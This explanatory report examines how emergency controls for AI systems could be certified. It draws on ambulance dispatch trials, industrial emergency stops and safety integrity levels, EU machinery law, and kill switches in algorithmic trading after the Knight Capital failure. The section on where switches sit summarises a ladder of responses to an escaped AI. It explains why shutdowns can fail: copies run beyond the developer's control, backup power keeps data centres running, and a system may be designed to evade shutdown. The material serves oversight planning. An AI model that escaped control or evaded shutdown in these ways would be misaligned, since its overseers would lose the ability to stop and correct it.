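# Certifying the emergency controls of AI systems: kill switches, degraded modes and manual override

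## Emergency controls, and what it means to certify them

Emergency controls let people stop an AI system, limit how it operates or take over its work when it becomes dangerous. A *kill switch* quickly stops a system, or cuts off its access or ability to act. A *degraded mode* is a limited way of working that the system or its users fall back to when normal operation is unsafe or impossible. A *manual override* lets a person replace the system's decision or take over its task. Factories, aircraft and stock exchanges have long had such controls.

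In 2026 lawmakers began to demand emergency controls for AI. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US House introduced in July, would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, TechTarget reported. California's governor ordered work on a kill switch in September, and the EU's AI Act already contains a rule on stopping high-risk systems. Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government has rejected calls for a kill switch. It remains unclear who would trigger such a switch, what it would shut off and when, as Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* A more basic problem is how anyone outside the company would know that the switch works.

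Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a product meets stated requirements. Web and news searches in early December 2026 found no certification scheme devoted to emergency controls, though a company or ministry may run one without publishing it. The closest schemes cover trustworthy AI in general. *AI Assessment in Practice* describes one that treats human oversight as one aspect among several, and *Certification scheme for AI based systems* (Billeter, 2024) lists "Autonomy and Control" as one of four dimensions. In *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) come closer to covering emergency controls by asking developers to analyse scenarios in which a live application must shut down wholly or in part. That analysis alone does not show that the shutdown works.

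### An example: sending ambulances

An AI system in an ambulance control room might rank emergency calls by urgency and propose which ambulance to send. Annex III of the EU AI Act, in the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists systems that set priorities in emergency dispatch as high-risk.

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar tool at two Swedish dispatch centres, on lower-priority calls only. When an ambulance came free and at least two such patients were waiting, the tool marked the one with the highest predicted risk. The dispatcher then talked to the nurses who had taken the calls and decided. Across 1,245 of these situations, the ambulance went first to the sickest patient (judged by vital signs that staff measured later) 68.3% of the time with the tool and 62.5% without it, a difference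 of borderline statistical significance. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies in this field and found only two randomised trials, with no consistent improvement across dispatch outcomes. The benefit of these tools is therefore still uncertain.

Dispatchers override such a system by sending the ambulance to a different patient from the one it ranks first. The Swedish dispatchers did this in about a fifth of cases. Within the trial, these overrides look like a net loss, since Spangler and colleagues estimated afterwards that always following the tool would have raised the 68.3% to 72.2%. However, dispatchers had already excluded any situation where distance or danger at the scene would decide who went first, such as a patient lying outdoors in the cold, and those are the cases where an override is useful.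 The tool also displayed its own confidence, and its first choice was the sickest patient 78.5% of the time at high confidence and 67.4% at low. Dispatchers followed it almost equally often in both, which suggests that people who are free to override a system don't necessarily check it more closely when it is less reliable.

Degrading the system could mean showing the ranking only when the model is confident and leaving the other decisions to the dispatchers. Spangler and colleagues estimate that this would have picked the sickest patient 71.8% of the time, nearly as often as always following the ranking. A deeper fallback is to work on paper, which South East Coast Ambulance Service's *CAD Outage Paper Working Procedure* (2023) makes the default when some or all of the control room's systems are down. The procedure also requires staff to report any interruption in computer-aided dispatch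 (CAD) immediately.

Stopping the system means that the dispatcher receives no rankings or proposals from it. This is the easiest of the three controls to define, but it can hurt people. The evidence for that comes from failures of ordinary dispatch computers, which fill the role the AI would have.

In Victoria, Australia, a crash stopped the automatic dispatch of the nearest crews and left call-takers using pen and paper for almost two hours, according to AAP's *Pen and paper deployed as emergency system crashes*. After another crash there, a union representative said that crews had to radio in their positions and that the crew sent was often not the nearest. Officials replied that every case in the most serious category had been dispatched properly, according to The Canberra Times' *Triple zero crash prompts ambo code red*. During an outage in Scotland, a call handler in the South Queensferry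 control room took down by hand the details of a man in cardiac arrest in Aberdeen. The note did not reach the dispatch team, the ambulance took 33 minutes and the man died, according to The Press and Journal's *Investigation launched as caller dies from cardiac arrest in Aberdeen*. The investigation had only just begun when the article was published, so it was not yet known how far the delay contributed to his death.

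In Fort Worth, Texas, by contrast, dispatchers disconnected their computers after an attack and worked with radios, maps and paper. Response times suffered for days, but the ambulance agency, MedStar, told reporters that no patients were harmed, according to EMS1. MedStar said this was partly because its standing plan sent several agencies to each call, so a firefighter could keep a patient stable until a paramedic came. The claim is MedStar's own, but the explanation is plausible because the fallback had spare capacity before the attack.

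These cases bear on what engineers call the *safe state*, the condition a system should be in after it stops so that it causes no further harm. A metal press is in its safe state when it stands still. But if a dispatch system stops and its screen goes blank, callers are left waiting, so its safe state must include people who can act on the open calls having the details of every one.

### Where the switch sits

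An AI product has more points where somebody can cut it off than a press, which has one plug. These are the chips, data centre and network connections it depends on, its own software, and the model, which another company may run.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), published in November 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, places possible kill switches at several levels, from hardware up to the software and communications through which a system acts. Each level has one or more owners. An owner is whoever has the technical control to carry out a shutdown, and need not be the developer. Each level also offers narrow and broad actions, and the broader ones disrupt more bystanders. An operator can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre, and can block a single network address or cut the connections among many. Actions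 at higher levels include restricting the API, the interface through which other software calls the model, and blocking the harness, the software around a model that lets it use tools.

In the dispatch example, the ambulance service probably controls only the topmost switch, which turns off the ranking on its own screens. The model's developer can cut off this one customer or withdraw the model from everybody. The data centre's operator can disconnect machines that may also be serving a hospital.

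In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut all foreign nationals off its two newest models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) recounts that Anthropic could not verify nationality at scale, so the order became in effect a global shutdown. Users in Britain lost access without warning, according to NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*. A British control room whose dispatch product ran on one of those models would have lost that product the same day, even though it had no fault and nobody in the room had switched it off.

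Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, cover similar ground from the side of failure. They arrange the responses to an escaped AI system as a ladder:

1. detecting and monitoring its activity;
2. disconnecting it from the network voluntarily and revoking its credentials;
3. shutting down the model;
4. shutting down the facility;
5. compelling network providers to disconnect it;
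6. cutting the facility off the electricity grid.

Each of these measures can fail. Shutting down the model does not stop copies already running on machines the developer does not control. Cutting grid power is the least precise and most costly measure, and in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection.

Their scenario involves a system that works against the people trying to stop it. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), researchers do not yet know whether humans could stop a system designed to evade them. A malfunctioning ranking tool does not resist being stopped. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses this difference to decide which kind of containment suits a catastrophic incident from which people can still regain control. He recommends pre-installed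 circuit-breakers for accidental loss of control, which trip automatically and reset quickly, like a trading halt, and deliberate, authorised escalation against an adversary. Testers can rehearse the accidental case fairly convincingly, but the adversarial case is much harder because a pass against today's simulated opponent is little evidence that the control would stop a more capable one.

Feldgoise and colleagues list what anyone ordering a shutdown needs to know: where the incident comes from, which is the least disruptive measure that will halt it, who owns that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. A certifier could check ownership, contact details and the means of verification long before any incident, but only for owners who take part. A certificate for the dispatch product does not cover the data centre's switch unless the data centre's operator has agreed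 to a test.

### Who does what in certification

Certification divides the work among several bodies. A *standard-writer* sets the requirement, for instance that the ranking must disappear within a stated number of seconds and that every open call must stay visible. A *test laboratory* runs the test and reports what it measured. A *certifier* reviews the report, decides whether the product meets the requirement, and issues the certificate or later withdraws it. An *accreditor* examines whether the laboratory and the certifier are competent and impartial, but does not examine the product. The international standard for laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025, for product certifiers ISO/IEC 17065, and for accreditors ISO/IEC 17011. A *regulator* decides whether the law requires a certificate and what happens to a seller without one.

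One organisation may hold more than one of these roles. *Certification Scheme for TÜV Rheinland China Mark* (Chen, 2024) sets out the company's own procedure for evaluating and certifying the safety of AI systems and products. This is common, and it is why accreditors look at impartiality.

Other kinds of checking give a buyer less than certification does, or something different. In a *self-assessment*, the maker or operator checks its own product. An *audit* examines records and practices and reports findings, but doesn't have to give a pass or fail. A *licence* is a public authority's permission to sell or operate. The authority may rely on a certificate, but it may also refuse a licence for reasons no laboratory can measure.

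Not every AI product needs a certificate. According to Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German expert network on AI, the need depends on the risk to life and other legally protected interests and on how far humans can intervene. The second criterion creates a problem if products count as less critical because humans can intervene, since an untested override can then be used to justify not testing the product.

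Even with a test, "works" has two meanings. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) separates verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. A stop button that blanks the ranking in two seconds, as specified, passes verification. If the blank screen leaves callers without ambulances, the specification was wrong, and only validation would catch the error.

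A cryptographer argues in acatech's *Certification of AI* that AI systems that keep learning may need regular re-certification, and that existing certification is often too slow for this. The Swedish tool did not learn while in use, but its developers still retrained it twice during the trial, once because they suspected that its performance was slipping. Retraining should not affect a stop button that is outside the model, but it could well alter the override, which depends on how far dispatchers trust what the model shows them.

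### What emergency management adds

Engineers test whether a control works, while emergency managers assume that something will fail anyway and plan what everyone will do next. Gruetzemacher lists the usual steps in handling an AI incident as detection, verification, response and recovery, and notes that they align closely with the incident-response cycle from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's cycle also includes preparation at the start and a review at the end.

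Ambulance services already plan this way. London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year’s Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) describes layered contingency plans, often supported by external partners and other ambulance services, for a service that receives 1.6 million calls a year. Plans need to cover authority as carefully as capacity. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, hold that an institution using a model for consequential decisions must specify who reviews the output and who can override it. They do not accept a documented commitment as proof of compliance, and that is a fair rule for emergency plans too. Belson's *CAD outage, confusion highlighted in Baltimore in-custody death* describes dispatchers, police officers and firefighters confused over calls during a dispatch outage that coincided with a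 40-minute wait for medics. Rehearsing an emergency plan might prevent such confusion, but having one on paper does not.

Recovery also carries a risk. Gruetzemacher warns that people who lift containment before they have removed the threat end up back where they started. The same happens when a tired supervisor switches a faulty ranking back on at the end of a shift.

Applied to the dispatch product, these ideas become requirements that a standard-writer could set down:

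| Element of emergency management | Requirement for the dispatch product |
|---|---|
| Plan | The maker states which faults call for an override, a degraded mode or a full stop, and what the control room does in each case. |
| Named authority | On every shift one named role may stop the system without asking permission, and has current contacts for the owners of switches at other levels. |
| Exercises | Staff can rehearse the stop and the change to paper without putting real callers at risk. |
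| Continuity of service | After a stop, the details and waiting time of every open call remain available in a form that people can use without the AI. |
| Recovery | The ranking stays off until someone has found and removed the cause, and staff have entered the calls they handled on paper. |
| Learning | The system records who stopped it, when, and what it was proposing at the time. |

The maker can build some of this into the software. The ambulance service is responsible for the rest, since it hires the staff, writes the rota and decides how often to practise. A laboratory that receives only the software can confirm that the list of open calls prints when the ranking stops, but a tester has to go to the control room to find out whether the night shift knows what to do with the printout.

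## Emergency stops on industrial machines and plants

The emergency stop on a factory machine, usually a red button on a yellow background, is the oldest kill switch with detailed written rules. The international standard *Safety of machinery* (ISO, 2015), known as ISO 13850, requires that a single human action trigger the stop. The stop must work at all times and in every operating mode. It overrides everything else the machine does, but must not impair other protective functions, such as releasing a trapped person or putting out a fire. ISO (1996) already gave the stop this priority.

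Once someone has pressed the emergency stop button, the machine stays stopped until a person deliberately resets it. Resetting must not restart the machine, only allow a separate command to restart it. Otherwise, someone who releases the button could start a press while a colleague still has a hand in it.

ISO 13850 also requires that the person pressing an emergency stop not have to think about its effects, so the designer must work them out beforehand. For instance, a magnetic chuck holding a workpiece may need to stay powered during the stop so that the piece does not fly off. The emergency stop is also a backup, and a manufacturer may not fit one in place of guards.

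How the machine comes to rest depends on its *stop category*, which another standard, IEC 60204-1, defines:

| Stop category | What happens | Suitable for an emergency? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off at once. | Yes |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then the power goes off. | Yes |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and keeps its power. | No |

The definitions come from Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, and the last column follows wenglor's *Stop Category*. The machine's risk assessment determines the choice of category, according to Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1*. For a heavy saw blade that coasts for a minute after losing power, category 1 would be the better choice, because letting the blade coast is more dangerous than having the motor brake it first.

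### Shutdown systems in process plants

Pressure in a refinery can become dangerous before anyone notices, so such plants have *safety instrumented systems*, which halt the process automatically. Feldgoise and colleagues cite them as an established industrial example of a kill switch. The general standard for electronic safety systems is IEC 61508, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to process plants.

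A typical shutdown system has a sensor that measures pressure, a small dedicated computer that compares the reading with a limit, and a valve that closes when the reading exceeds it. IEC 61511 requires the plant's normal controller to be separate enough from this system that its faults cannot compromise the shutdown, unless the controller itself meets the safety standard. A controller failure may be what makes the shutdown necessary. If the controller and the shutdown system relied on the same pressure sensor and it stuck at a normal reading, neither would react to a rise in pressure.

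Engineers rate each shutdown function by its average *probability of failure on demand*, meaning the chance that it does not work when the plant needs it. The rating is a *safety integrity level*, or SIL. Two equipment makers, Prelectronics and Pepperl+Fuchs, publish the same bands:

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | At most 1 failure in 10 demands |
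| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | At most 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | At most 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | At most 1 in 10,000 |

These bands apply to functions that a plant needs no more than about once a year. For functions in frequent or continuous use, engineers count dangerous failures per hour instead.

### Calculating the chance of failure

A shutdown valve may stand open for years, and nobody notices if it seizes in that position. Periodic *proof tests* reveal such hidden faults, and the interval between tests largely determines how far anyone can trust the valve.

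Let λ be the rate at which hidden dangerous faults arise, in faults per year, and T the time between proof tests, in years. Just after a test the valve works. At a time t after the test, the probability that a fault has arisen is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. It climbs in an almost straight line from zero to λT just before the next test. The average over the interval is half the final value:

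average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T ÷ 2

HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses the same equation. Take a valve with 0.02 hidden dangerous faults a year, or one in fifty years. With yearly tests the result is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01. With quarterly tests it is 0.02 × 0.25 ÷ 2 = 0.0025. (The exact value for yearly tests is 0.00993, so the approximation costs very little here.)

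On the approximate figures, testing the same valve more often moves it from the edge of SIL 1 into SIL 2. A full SIL rating also depends on how the maker designed the system, but no design makes up for skipped tests. IEC 61511, as quoted in Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?*, ties the frequency of proof tests to this calculation for the system as installed in its operating environment. A plant that skips its tests therefore no longer has the reliability it calculated, even if the valve came with a certificate.

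The formula assumes a single channel, with no second valve behind the first, and a constant fault rate. It also assumes that each test finds every hidden fault. HSE adds that repairs must be short compared with the test interval, and that demands must come at most once a year and at most twice as often as the proof tests.

That last assumption can easily fail. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* splits the calculation between faults that the test can find and faults that stay hidden for the system's whole life. If the test finds 90% of faults and the valve stays in service for ten years, yearly tests give an average of 0.009 + 0.010 = 0.019, almost double the earlier result. Quarterly tests reduce it only to about 0.012, which is worse than the result with a complete test once a year.

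A second shutdown valve adds less protection if a single cause, such as corrosive fluid or a maintenance mistake, can disable both valves. If the valves fail independently and either can stop the process, the average probability that both fail is (λT)² ÷ 3, or about 0.00013 with yearly tests. The formula in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) includes a term for the fraction of faults that the valves share. If that fraction is 10%, the probability rises to about 0.0011, and shared faults account for nine-tenths of it.

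All of this applies to random hardware failures. A programming error, by contrast, is present from the start and causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur, so repeating a test that missed it will not reveal it. IEC 61508 addresses such errors with requirements for how developers specify, write and check software.

### Machine learning in EU machinery law

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive. Its rules for the emergency stop largely match ISO 13850. It also requires that a stop also halt linked equipment whose continued operation may be dangerous, that losing power or a network connection create no hazard, and that users be able to test safety functions where applicable.

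The regulation's main change for machine learning is in who checks the product, because makers cannot rely on self-assessment alone for six categories. One is safety components that use machine learning to protect people and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". An example might be a separately sold camera system that stops a robot arm when it recognises a person. Another category is machines with such a system built in, though only that system needs outside assessment.

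The maker of such a product must involve a *notified body*, an organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products before sale. The notified body does this in one of three ways: it examines the design, and the maker then ensures that production matches it; it approves and monitors the maker's quality system; or it checks the individual machine.

Under a milder rule, makers of other presence detectors, such as light curtains, may assess their products themselves if they follow harmonised standards (European standards that the EU recognises for this purpose) covering all the relevant requirements. Emergency stop devices as such are on neither list, so their makers can assess them themselves and sell them in the EU without certification by an independent notified body, although a buyer may ask for it. Machine learning is treated more strictly because the criteria for the strict list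 include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of new technology.

The number of products the strict rule will cover depends on how "self-evolving" is interpreted. Intertek (2025), a testing company, observes that most machine-learning models stop changing once they are in use, so a narrow reading would exclude them. Intertek favours a broader reading that includes systems trained beforehand, but this is not an official interpretation, and a testing company stands to gain work from it. The European Commission's guide might settle the question, but in 2026 IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, described only draft chapters whose content could still change.

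Self-evolving control systems must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe. Their safety software must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and each record must be kept for a year.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and exempted machinery from the direct application of most of the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for AI exist under the machinery regulation, makers may use those written for the AI Act. The Omnibus did not change the machinery regulation's list of categories or the role of notified bodies.

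In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026), the European trade union officials Ståhl and Romani object that this leaves workers in limbo for two years. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, in effect replies in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the basic safety requirements still apply and that the new obligations will only move to another law. EUROGIP is right that there is no complete gap. The AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products, such as lifts or toys, do not start until August 2028 either. But the forklift example exposes a weakness, because the machinery regulation provides for decision records so that makers can prove compliance when an authority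 asks, and this gives the driver no right to see them.

None of this applies to the ambulance dispatch product, because the law defines machinery as having at least one moving part and the product is a ranking on a screen.

### What carries over to AI

Of the principles behind industrial emergency stops, independence carries over best to AI systems. If the dispatcher's stop button sends its request through the same server that runs the ranking, the button will not work when that server freezes. The switch should therefore run in separate software that keeps working when the model fails. As with industrial machines, two ways of shutting off a model provide little more protection than one if both depend on the same login service.

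The stop's priority and the rule on resetting also apply to AI systems, though they conflict with common practice in computing. Data centres often use software that automatically restarts failed programs, because customers want them back quickly. Such a restart would undo an emergency stop, so an AI product needs a stop that overrides automatic restarts and stays in force until a named person lifts it.

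Regular proof tests make sense for software kill switches too, since they can also fail unnoticed. A password expires, an engineer adds a server that is missing from the shut-off list, or the person with the authority to act leaves the company. A test that only checks whether the button lights up would miss all three. Such faults probably cluster around updates and staff changes, so the formula's constant rate fits them poorly, and a test after every major change is worth more than one on a fixed date. There is also no long record of failures to supply a figure like 0.02, and trial stops can replace that record only if there are enough of them. The formula does not suit manual override, which the Swedish dispatchers used far more often than once a year.

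The analogy weakens when a model runs in many copies. ISO 13850 uses the term *span of control* for the predetermined section of machinery that a given button stops. A press has a fixed span and one power supply, but a commercial model may run in several data centres at once, and when one copy stops, the others can take over its work. Feldgoise and colleagues distinguish a malicious customer, whom the operator can cut off individually, from an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge, whose shutdown may take several broad measures and more coordination. Nobody knows in advance the span of control for an escaped agent.

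The hardest difference between industrial machines and AI systems is the safe state. ISO 13850 calls for a button that people can press without weighing the consequences, whereas Feldgoise and colleagues recommend looking for the least disruptive measure for AI, which requires weighing them. Both approaches are sensible in their own setting, because stopping an industrial press rarely hurts anyone else, while stopping a data centre can.

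Good design can narrow that difference. On the dispatch product, blanking the screen at once would resemble a category 0 stop. Printing every open call and then cutting off the ranking would resemble category 1. If there were enough staff to work from the printout, a dispatcher could stop the system this way without hesitation. Hiding the ranking while the model keeps running would be closer to category 2, which is unsuitable for emergencies. The ambulance service cannot do the same for the data centre, where somebody would have to judge whether the shutdown does more harm than the fault. ISO 13850 excludes machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and some AI systems would fall into that group.

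## Kill switches in algorithmic trading

In *algorithmic trading*, a computer program decides details of an order such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human involvement. Since January 2018, EU law has required firms that trade this way to have a kill switch. Because it has to stop software that acts quickly, this switch is a closer precedent for AI products than the emergency stop button on a press.

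### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. For about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold shares that neither Knight nor its customers wanted, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), set out the findings of its investigation in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

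The fault was in a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The router still contained code for a function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, activating it would set off an endless stream of orders.

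In late July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused an order marker that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August. Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once the market opened, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades.

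Knight's technicians looked for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers also still had Power Peg, so they began to do what the eighth was doing. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in some companies and sold short about $3.15 billion in others.

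### The missing controls

Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and no guidance for technicians on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried to diagnose the fault while the system was still live, and got it wrong. A kill switch would have been useful because, like an emergency stop on a machine, it can be used before anyone knows what the problem is.

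There was no automatic stop either. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a limit of $2 million, but exceeding the limit did not block further orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, which showed no limits, raised no alarm and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies of one trading group, but had not applied the idea to the router.

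US law already required stronger controls than Knight had. Rule 15c3-5, which took effect in stages during 2011, requires brokers with direct access to the exchanges to block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The SEC says the broker must, with a few exceptions, have direct and exclusive control of these safeguards. The rule doesn't mention a kill switch by name, but the SEC concluded that Knight needed clear instructions on when to disconnect.

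The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires brokers to assess their own controls. A broker must review the effectiveness of its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must then certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

Knight's chief executive signed such a statement in March 2012, less than five months before the failure. The SEC found it defective because it said only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, a drafting error that the chief executive had overlooked. The more serious weakness was in the initial assessment. Staff mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, which could reveal faults in those controls but not that others were missing. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

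An earlier accident had given Knight a chance to look more widely. In October 2011 it ran a weekend disaster recovery test, and on the Monday one trading desk was still using the test data to generate prices. That cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected the system concerned, without asking whether other systems could also send erroneous orders. (The accident is also a warning to anyone who tests emergency arrangements, since the test itself caused the loss.)

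After the 2012 failure, Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software deployment, routers, capital limits and incident response. The rule had not required any outside examination before the failure.

### The European kill switch

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a trading firm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it is connected to. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order, so that it can cancel orders selectively.

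*Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to a question from firms, allows a firm to combine several switches and procedures instead of using a single button. One decision must be enough to withdraw all orders or any subset of them.

Cancelling open orders would not by itself have stopped Knight, because its router kept sending new ones. Other parts of the regulation address this by requiring firms to have arrangements for shutting down an algorithm and systems that automatically disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions. The strategy stays off until a designated member of staff re-enables it, much as a machine's emergency stop stays in force until somebody resets it. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. Firms must also test whether staff with enough authority can reach one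 another in an emergency.

The regulation requires three kinds of checking that bear on the kill switch:

- *Conformance testing* shows whether the firm's system communicates properly with the trading venue's. It takes place before a firm first connects and before it deploys or materially updates an algorithm.
- *Stress testing* takes place every year, with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. It covers the kill switch as well as the trading system.
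- The *yearly self-assessment and validation* covers the firm's algorithms, governance, continuity plans and overall compliance. The firm's risk managers write the report, its internal auditors (if it has any) audit it, and senior management approves it.

Stress testing the kill switch is a good requirement, since people are most likely to need the switch when the system is overloaded. But the required load is twice the peak of the firm's ordinary trading, and a runaway algorithm might well exceed that. The stress tests must also leave the live system unaffected. Knight's fault was a difference between one live server and the other seven, which a test on a separate, correctly installed copy would have missed. Such a test could also miss a kill switch that works on the test system but has lost its connection to one live server.

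### Who checks

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to provide a test system and their members to use it. The conformance test includes cancelling an order and the "cancel on disconnect" command, which withdraws a member's orders if its connection fails. This comes close to testing a kill switch, but it does not show whether a member can cancel all its orders at every venue at once.

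Before deploying an algorithm, members must also certify to the venue that they have tested it against causing disorderly trading. The venue does not have to check whether those tests were adequate. Responsibility is therefore divided as follows:

| Check | Who carries it out | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|
| Stress tests and yearly self-assessment | The firm | The firm's senior management, and the supervisor if it asks |
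| Conformance test | The firm, on the venue's test system | The firm only |
| Yearly risk-based assessment of members, including their policy on using the kill switch | The venue | The venue, which can suspend a member |
| Supervisory review | The national financial supervisor | The supervisor, which may publish general findings |

No outside body issues a certificate at any of these stages. However, a trading venue must also be able to cancel a member's orders itself, for instance at the member's request when the member's own system cannot. This gives the firm a backup that does not depend on its own software, although someone at the firm still has to contact the venue.

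Self-assessment has advantages in this field. Firms change their algorithms often, know them better than an outsider would, and lose their own money when a control fails. All of this was true of Knight, but its reviews still left out the router. Its trades also moved prices for everyone else. In 37 stocks, they made up more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10 percent. A firm's incentive to be careful is even weaker when other people bear most of the harm, as they would if an ambulance dispatch system failed.

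### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

Britain has kept the EU regulation, and its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined how ten trading firms comply with it. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that self-assessments have improved since 2018 and that all ten firms had adequate *pre-trade controls*, the automatic limits that block an order before it reaches the market. But some self-assessments left out whole parts of the regulation, such as those on outsourcing and compliance staff training. Some firms had not documented who was responsible for the controls, and those using algorithms from outside suppliers relied on the suppliers' simulations.

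Some firms had asked external auditors to review their self-assessments. The FCA counts this as good practice because the reviews often led to recommendations that the firms then followed up, which suggests that outside reviewers find things firms miss. The FCA's own follow-up was light. It required formal attestations of progress from two firms and had made no further data requests by September, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

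EU supervisors jointly reviewed pre-trade controls in 2024, prompted by a sudden crash in Nordic markets in 2022. Most firms had built such controls into their trading, but practices varied and were "not always robust", according to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). One recommendation addresses Knight's fault almost exactly. When a program splits a large order into small ones, the firm should check their running total against the original order, so that the program cannot loop indefinitely. ESMA also expects firms to be able to suspend an outside supplier's algorithm without the supplier's consent. The briefing is not binding, as ESMA (2026) notes in announcing it.

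FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, still finds brokers without reasonable order limits or capital thresholds, and others that set them at unreasonable levels, according to its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Knight lacked such limits in 2012. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes periodic tests of the controls as the basis for the chief executive's yearly certification, a firmer basis than Knight's list of controls.

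None of these reviews gives results for the kill switch itself. The FCA's published findings do not mention it, and the EU's joint review was about pre-trade controls. Firms may well test their kill switches thoroughly, but there are no public figures on how quickly or reliably they work.

ESMA reports that some market participants use techniques such as deep learning and generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional trading software then acts on, often without human intervention. The EU's trading rules do not mention AI, and the AI Act does not currently list AI-based trading as high-risk, so ESMA relies on the existing rules. It wants supervisors to check how firms deal with AI in their yearly self-assessments. It also recommends that firms consider retesting after they retrain a model or change the logic of the kill switch, and warns that many small adjustments can add up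 to a material change that nobody has tested. FINRA has begun to consider AI agents, which may need new forms of oversight such as tracking their actions and restricting their access to systems, according to Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

The kill switch should work equally well on an AI-based strategy, as long as it acts on the orders leaving the firm and not on the model that prompted them. But AI makes it harder to decide when to use the switch, because staff may not be able to tell an unusual but sound strategy from a malfunction.

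### Cancelled orders and remaining positions

Cancelling orders is unusually well suited to testing. A tester can count the open orders at each venue, give the command, and time how long the count takes to reach zero. The venue's records provide a check independent of the firm. The regulation's only time limit is "immediately", so a certification scheme would have to set a limit in seconds.

Reaching zero does not put the firm in a safe state, however, because it still owns whatever it has bought and owes whatever it has sold short. Knight's positions came to about $6.65 billion after 45 minutes. If they had grown at a steady pace, a stop after five minutes would have limited them to about $740 million, but it could not have undone the trades already made.

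Stopping an algorithm can create a new risk. Suppose it buys shares and normally sells a matching contract a moment later to protect the firm against a fall in price. If the kill switch stops it between the two trades, the firm is left unprotected. Selling the shares quickly could push the price down, while holding them exposes the firm to further losses. Which is worse depends on the market that day.

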